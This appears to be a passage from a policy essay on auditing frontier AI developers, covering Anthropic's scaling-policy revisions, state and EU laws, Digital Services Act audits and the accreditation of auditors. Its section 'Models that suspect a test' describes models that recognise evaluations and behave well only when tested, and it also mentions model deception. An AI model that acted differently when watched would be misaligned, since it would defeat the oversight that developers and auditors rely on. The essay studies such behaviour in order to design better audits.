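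Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February revision broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. For an auditor, the danger is that a developer could miss a deadline in March, delete it in June and pass a review in December.

Defenders reply that the policy always allowed revisions, that Anthropic wrote the early rules before anyone knew how to measure the risks, and that some of those rules distorted its safety work. They are partly right, because a developer that discovers a better test should use it, and forcing it to keep a bad threshold would make nobody safer. Revisions can also make a framework easier to audit. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the newer threshold definitions are more specific.

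Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewer, according to Signal and Syntax's *Anthropic updates its Responsible Scaling Policy to expand external review* (2026).

The auditor can judge each release against the version of the framework in force that day, so the missed deadline in March still counts after a revision. The report should also list every promise the developer has weakened, strengthened or removed since the last audit, with the developer's reasons. The developer could agree that a weaker promise takes effect only after 60 days' public notice, which would keep it from relaxing a threshold the week before a model crosses it. A developer could still weaken its framework, but outsiders would know before it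 acted on the change.

### Models that suspect a test

Many tests depend on a model behaving as it would in real use. METR's main objection to the evidence on Opus 4.6 was that the model may have recognized some of the tests. Anthropic's August report lists the same problem among its limitations.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real situations but always behaves well when it detects signs of a test. If it detects those signs in 960 of 1,000 tests, only the other 40 can reveal the misbehavior, and there is about a 45% chance that none of them will. An auditor who counted all 1,000 tests as evidence would be far too confident.

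Treating every test in which the model voiced suspicion as invalid assumes the worst case, since a model can mention the possibility of a test without believing it or changing its behavior. But a model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, so auditors can't solve the problem just by discarding the tests in which it voiced suspicion.

Auditors can also look for evidence outside the tests, such as records of how a model behaved during employees' ordinary work. The model is less likely to mistake that work for a test, although it may suspect monitoring there too. Auditors with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs that it suspects a test without saying so, and Brundage and colleagues include this kind of investigation in AAL-2. METR also proposes studying whether a developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. If the safeguards would stop even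 a model that was trying to cause harm, auditors have less need to know whether it behaved honestly in a test.

The problem affects a compliance review less, because whether the safety officer signed doesn't depend on what the model suspected. It mostly affects the next step, when someone relies on the test result that the officer compared with the threshold.

### Tests that fall behind

Models may also improve faster than the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko) makes a similar point about evaluation methods in general. This is partly because tests become too easy. If one model solves 98 of 100 tasks and the next solves 99, the scores can't show whether the second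 is slightly or vastly better at harder work. A commentary on Anthropic's latest risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy in this way.

Auditors can turn to broader measures, but these are harder to interpret. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic believed AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI). The two figures don't directly conflict, because Anthropic compared research with and without AI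 while METR compared two periods. But whether a developer has crossed a threshold could depend on which measure the threshold uses.

An annual review of six releases will also end after newer models have replaced most of them. The review can still be useful, because a developer's procedures change more slowly than its models. If the release software blocks unsigned models in March, it probably still does in September. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing governance periodically, reviewing each major release, and automatically monitoring whatever changes from day to day.

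An oversight at Anthropic illustrates the need for monitoring. According to the same commentary, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. The gap led Anthropic to revise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A monitor that sends harmless imitations of dangerous requests every day, through every route customers use, has a good chance of finding such a gap within days. An auditor could then check the monitor's records and ask what the developer did about each failure.

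### No record of losses

Catastrophes are too rare to compare statistically, so an auditor can't say that developers who pass a review have, for example, half the risk of those who fail.

The absence of disasters is weak evidence for the same reason. METR wrote that it was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence against frequent or obvious failures. But if a model had a 5% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, six weeks without one would still be more than 99% likely.

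Smaller failures provide a better record. METR proposes analyzing incidents inside AI companies and asking whether training may be hiding signs of worse behavior. If several developers reported such incidents in the same way, auditors could learn which controls fail most often and test those first.

Developers may hesitate to record events that make them look bad, and a careful developer may report more of them because it searches more thoroughly. An auditor should therefore read a low count together with the records of how the developer searched. The auditor can also secretly stage a few harmless failures, with senior management's consent, and check how many the developer logs.

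## Giving an audit legal effect

Most outside reviews of frontier developers have so far been voluntary, and outsiders have decided for themselves how much to trust the results. A law can change this by requiring an audit, by accepting a certificate as proof that a company has met a legal duty, or by limiting what an injured person can recover from a certified company.

A bad audit does more harm when it has legal effect. A careless SOC 2 report misleads customers who chose to rely on it. PIP needed a private certifier's approval to sell its breast implants in the EU, so the certifier's mistakes affected women who had never seen a certificate.

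Limiting liability also changes what a developer will spend on safety. Suppose a $3 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $100 million court judgment from 5% to 1%. It is worth buying because it saves $4 million on average. If a certificate halves the chance that injured people win in court, the safeguard saves only $2 million, less than it costs. If the certificate blocks their lawsuits altogether, the safeguard saves nothing. The developer will then buy it only if the auditor insists, so the audit standard has to require the safeguards that the threat of a lawsuit previously made worth buying.

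Even without a special law, a company can offer its certificate in court as evidence that it took reasonable care, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

### What the framework laws require

Three US states and the EU now have rules on safety frameworks. All four expect the developer to follow its own framework, but only Illinois requires a yearly audit of whether it does.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | EU Code of Practice |
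|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for the framework and the audit | Published in July 2025 |
| Developers covered | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Those that sign |
| Publication | Framework | Framework | Framework | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Outside review | None required | None required | Yearly compliance audit | Outside tests of models, with exceptions |

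**California** law requires large frontier developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, according to a California Legislature analysis. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of third parties to assess risks (DLA Piper, 2025). A developer must therefore describe its approach to outside review, but that approach can be very modest.

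The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the leading developers, which may worry more about publicity.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required a yearly audit of whether a developer followed its own framework. Legislators removed that requirement, as well as audit requirements in several other California AI bills (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

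**New York** imposes similar duties. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and that the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules. Davis Polk explains that this office will enforce some provisions and the Attorney General will enforce others. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the final version caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the earlier amounts.

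**The EU's** AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks that could harm people on a large scale. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. A developer that signs it agrees to write a framework, follow it and give the European Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. At least once a year, the developer must also review whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, but it may do this itself.

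The Code does require qualified outside evaluators to test a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for evaluators and found none. These evaluators don't audit the company's conduct, so in the previous section's example, they might discover that the model helps untrained people with laboratory work but wouldn't necessarily learn that the developer had released an untested version.

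Adhering to the Code is not, under its own terms, conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the law. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The audit in Illinois

On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work.

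The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with this part of the law, including the duty to follow the framework. The developer must give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.

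The auditor's report must explain whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also name the people who did the audit and describe their conflicts of interest, methods and evidence. A lead auditor signs it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

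This is more informative than an ISO certificate and, for the general public, than a SOC 2 report. The hypothetical developer that changed its fourth model after testing it would probably have to disclose the lapse, because releasing an untested model is a material deviation from a promise to test every model before release.

The developer, however, makes the redactions. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. State officials receive only the redacted report, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The Act exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests if officials obtain them, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might.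 Letting the Attorney General's staff read the full report in a secure room would be a simple improvement.

The timing will also limit the first audits, because the Act's duty to follow a framework begins on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor. An auditor that starts in early 2028 will have only weeks of conduct to examine under Illinois law, but would have more if it waited until autumn.

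The audit could affect other legal duties. The Act forbids a large developer to make materially false statements about its compliance with its framework, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer accused of overstating its compliance could cite a clean audit in its defense. That defense should fail if the developer withheld evidence from the auditor.

A developer may also be able to comply with the Act by complying with a federal law that Illinois has designated as equivalent. Illinois can designate a federal law only if it includes comparable outside audits. Failing to meet the federal requirements would then violate Illinois law as well.

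### State-approved private verifiers

Some legislators want the state to approve auditors, who would then judge whether AI systems are safe enough. The best-known attempt is California's SB 813, which changed so much in 18 months that articles about it may describe different plans.

The March 2025 version would have had the state's Attorney General approve private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. Each would have written its own plan for judging AI models and applications, which the Attorney General could not have modified. If a certified system injured someone, certification would have been a defense to any claim except one for intentional misconduct.

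The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) criticizes this protection with an example. A company buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

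Supporters argued that certifiers could adapt faster than a government agency. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that independent experts could set strong standards while remaining accountable to government. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the voluntary design for managing risk without heavy regulation, but warned against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should certify good faith.

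The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. An injured person could then have won by producing evidence of carelessness. This would have been better than near-total immunity, but the evidence would often be on the developer's computers, where an injured person would struggle to get it.

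Later versions of the bill also dropped the presumption. The versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) first replaced the Attorney General with a new state commission, then replaced the commission with the existing Government Operations Agency. The Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis describes an intermediate version in which the commission would have published both minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety, but the final law contains neither set of standards.

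Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria for approving independent verification organizations. Applicants will propose their own benchmarks and methods. Verifiers may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers that have conflicts of interest, misrepresent facts or keep poor records.

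No developer has to use a verifier, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and flexible (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025, when they argued that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

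| | SB 813 in March 2025 | SB 813 as enacted | Federal Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | The certifiers | Verifiers propose measures; no state safety target | Congress, with guidance from a federal center |
| Who approves verifiers | Attorney General | Government Operations Agency | The federal center |
| Is it compulsory? | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
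| What the developer gains | A defense against most injury claims | Evidence that a court may consider | It meets its legal duty to have an audit |
| Status | Replaced by later versions | Signed September 9, 2026 | Discussion draft, released in June 2026 |

The federal draft comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would require two audits a year, in which the verifier would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. The federal center would license verifiers, review their results and refer possible violations to the US Attorney General.

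Fathom told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it expected similar bills in several states. Under the original idea, a company that met a heightened standard of care would receive some protection from lawsuits. A Virginia bill summarized in LegiList's *SB 384* (2026) would license verifiers to assess AI systems against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The law Virginia enacted in April 2026 only orders officials to study the idea, according to DLA Piper. A 2026 bill before the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers and create a council to advise on licensing.

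California was therefore moving away from legal protection. That avoids shielding careless developers, but it also removes much of the reason to volunteer for verification. A developer might still want an approved verifier's report to show customers or its insurer, or to use in a future lawsuit, and a state agency could require one before buying an AI system.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

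The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the nearest working precedent for compulsory audits against vague duties. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, must pay for an independent audit every year. The first reports became public in late 2024.

Some of the Act's rules are precise and easy to audit, such as the requirement that a large platform keep a public archive of its advertisements. Other duties are as open-ended as a safety framework. A platform must assess the systemic risks it creates, such as threats to elections or children's health, and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, but the Act doesn't define how much risk may remain.

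EU rules for these audits require the platform to give its auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor then decides the audit criteria and may comment on the platform's benchmarks. In the first round, auditors often accepted the platform's own definition of an unclear term and disclosed it in their reports. For example, a platform required to handle complaints in a "timely" way might define that as within seven days. An auditor who accepts this definition can test it precisely, but will count a six-day wait as compliant even when the complaint is from a child about bullying.

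Auditors also had to decide how many failures to tolerate, and some set the limit at 5%. For a platform that handles a million notices about illegal content, that would allow up to 50,000 errors. This may be reasonable for mislabeled spam but not for threats of violence, so a single limit for every duty makes little sense.

For each duty, the auditor concludes that the result is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Many of the first reports were therefore negative overall, even though the auditors had accepted most of what they tested. SOC 2 opinions, by contrast, are almost always clean. These auditors were at least willing to record failures when they had a specific legal question to answer. After receiving the auditor's recommendations, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow them or why it won't.

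The conclusions about systemic risk were less useful. Auditors can easily confirm that a platform carried out a risk assessment, consulted its experts and adopted measures, but they have more difficulty judging whether those measures protected anyone. Critics complain that such audits reward good procedures and leave the hardest questions unanswered. In some reports, the auditor gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, often the ones readers cared about most.

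Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act passed, that platforms could capture auditors they choose and pay. The Act limits this risk by forbidding fees that depend on the audit's result and barring auditors that have recently sold the platform other services, but it still lets platforms choose their auditors.

Defenders can reply that the audit is only one source of evidence for the Commission, which can demand documents, investigate and impose fines whatever the auditor concluded. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Illinois Attorney General, by contrast, can enforce the law but has no explicit right even to see the full audit report.

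A frontier AI law could borrow the duty to publish benchmarks and strengthen it by adding review by a regulator. The developer would propose a definition for each vague term, such as "extensive internal use", and the regulator would have 60 days to reject it before the audit. Auditors would still test against a clear rule, but the company being audited could no longer set that rule alone.

### Three designs compared

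The choice of yardstick matters more than the frequency of the audit. The invented developer from the previous section released a model with ordinary safeguards because 40% of untrained volunteers succeeded at the laboratory exercise with its help, short of the 50% threshold. Whether the developer passes an audit depends on the design:

| What the auditor checks | Result for this developer |
|---|---|
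| The developer's plan alone | It passes, because 40% is below its threshold |
| The plan plus a legal minimum | It passes if the minimum only requires a threshold, and may fail if the minimum requires an adequate one |
| Outcomes set by the state | It fails if the state requires stronger safeguards at 10% |

One option is to audit only whether a developer followed its own plan. Representative Daniel Didech's earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would have had an auditor check this each year. Homewood and colleagues argue for voluntary reviews of this kind. They say that staff perform better when they expect an audit, that an outsider may hear about problems employees haven't told senior management, and that competitors could gain evidence of one another's safety measures. That evidence might reduce the pressure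 to release untested models. An auditor can also start at once, because the plan already exists.

The main objection is that the law would punish a developer for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, so careful lawyers would advise developers to keep their promises vague. For example, a developer that promises 100 hours of expert testing and does 90 would break the law, while one that promises "appropriate" testing and does 10 hours might not.

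Publishing a framework helps because it can expose weak promises to customers, journalists and rivals, but I would not expect that to outweigh the developer's incentive to be vague. The people at risk from a biological weapon aren't the developer's customers. Illinois requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but the developer can act on a weaker rule before anyone outside learns of it.

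Brundage and colleagues favor auditing a company against its plan plus a legal minimum, because they want auditors to look beyond the company's own framework and define their own measures, not just confirm the ones the company selected. Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026. As the Assembly committee describes the proposal, independent evaluators would read a developer's unredacted risk report, publish their own view of the risk, and judge whether the developer's redactions were appropriate.

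Illinois has adopted a weak version. Its law specifies the subjects a framework must cover, much as the trust services criteria do for SOC 2, but not how strict the developer must be on any of them. The federal draft is stronger because it also requires an assessment of whether the framework is adequate.

Opponents doubt that anyone can define the minimum well. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" and pointed to its lack of standard procedures and professional rules. A minimum written today could also be obsolete within a year, or developers could treat it as all they need to do.

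A legislator can partly address this by starting with requirements that should still make sense when models are much more capable, such as testing the version that will be released, keeping a complete list of models, and giving someone outside the product team the power to stop a release. An agency can then set defaults for matters that change quickly, such as how many hours experts should spend on a test, and let a developer depart from them if it publishes its reasons. The complaint that few auditors exist supports phasing in the duty, but it is a weak reason to wait, because few firms will train AI auditors before anyone has to hire one.

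**Audit against outcomes set by the state.** The foundation Omidyar Network supported the June 2026 version of SB 813 because it expected the state to set goals for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and independent experts to verify the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June 2026 for rules like those for aircraft, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block or reverse a release. Having the state set the outcomes gives the public a say in how much risk is acceptable, which neither the developer nor its auditor has any special right to decide.

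The difficulty is that a regulator can measure pollution from a chimney but can't measure catastrophes that AI has not yet caused. If it uses test results instead, developers may train models to do well on the test. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected that no seven commissioners could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transportation and every other field that uses AI.

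Supporters can reply that a regulator doesn't need one target for everything. It could begin with outcomes that testers can measure, such as how often a model's safeguards stop expert requests for help with a known pathogen, and keep some test questions secret. Working groups could write the details for each field. This argument is convincing for safeguards against misuse but much less so for the risk that a model deceives its developer, because nobody can yet reliably measure that risk.

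For now, the best choice is an audit against both the developer's own plan and a legal minimum, with state-set outcomes added wherever testers can measure them consistently. Whichever design a legislature picks, passing the audit should not block lawsuits, because the auditor will have seen only part of the evidence and a later case may uncover the rest.

### Approving and supervising AI auditors

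The Illinois law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience with experts in frontier AI safety, but nobody licenses them. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, note that there is also no register of practitioners and no board to discipline them. Both writers co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from a new profession, but their description of the law is accurate.

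They also think the Act may exclude evaluation laboratories that have research relationships with developers, but the text bars financial interests, not research relationships. A group such as METR is a harder case, because it accepts no payment for its evaluations but gets free use of companies' models. Illinois should clarify whether that free use counts as a financial interest, since the rule could otherwise exclude some of the people best able to do the work.

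Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation program with separate endorsements for specialties, so an auditor might qualify to examine information security but not biological risk. This suits frontier AI better than one general license, because hardly anyone is expert in both. They also want standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Finally, they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

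One proposal would have a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," modeled on the PCAOB, oversee the auditors. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. As a nonprofit, it could hire experts and revise its methods faster than most agencies. SB 813 creates part of this system. A California agency will be able to suspend or remove approved verifiers, but developers don't have to use an approved verifier at all.

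Peer review and accreditation in existing schemes check only a sample of auditors' work. There are so few frontier developers that an oversight body could check every audit by repeating its most important tests. If ten developers each paid $1 million for a yearly audit, and repeating those tests cost a fifth as much, checking all ten would cost $2 million a year. The body could cover this by charging developers a fee, set in advance so that no developer could cut the body's funding after a bad result.

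The small number of auditors is a bigger problem than the cost. If only three firms can do the work, revoking one firm's accreditation could leave several developers without a legal auditor, so the oversight body might hesitate to do it. It therefore also needs milder penalties, such as fines, compulsory repeat audits or bans on particular staff. It could also let a provisional auditor work alongside an experienced one, which would gradually add competitors.

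Brundage and colleagues also recommend "targeted safe harbors" for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practices. These can be confused with the safe harbor in the original SB 813, which was for developers. Without protection, an evaluator who breaks through a model's safeguards to test them might face legal action for violating the developer's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues add that the protection must not leave a liability gap, so it should not excuse a developer whose model hurts someone.

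An oversight body would take time to set up, and the first compulsory audits are close. California's criteria for verifiers are due on January 1, 2028, the same day Illinois's audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before either state has approved any. Illinois could reduce the risk by publishing interim guidance in 2027 on what counts as competence and asking each auditor to keep its working papers for later inspection.
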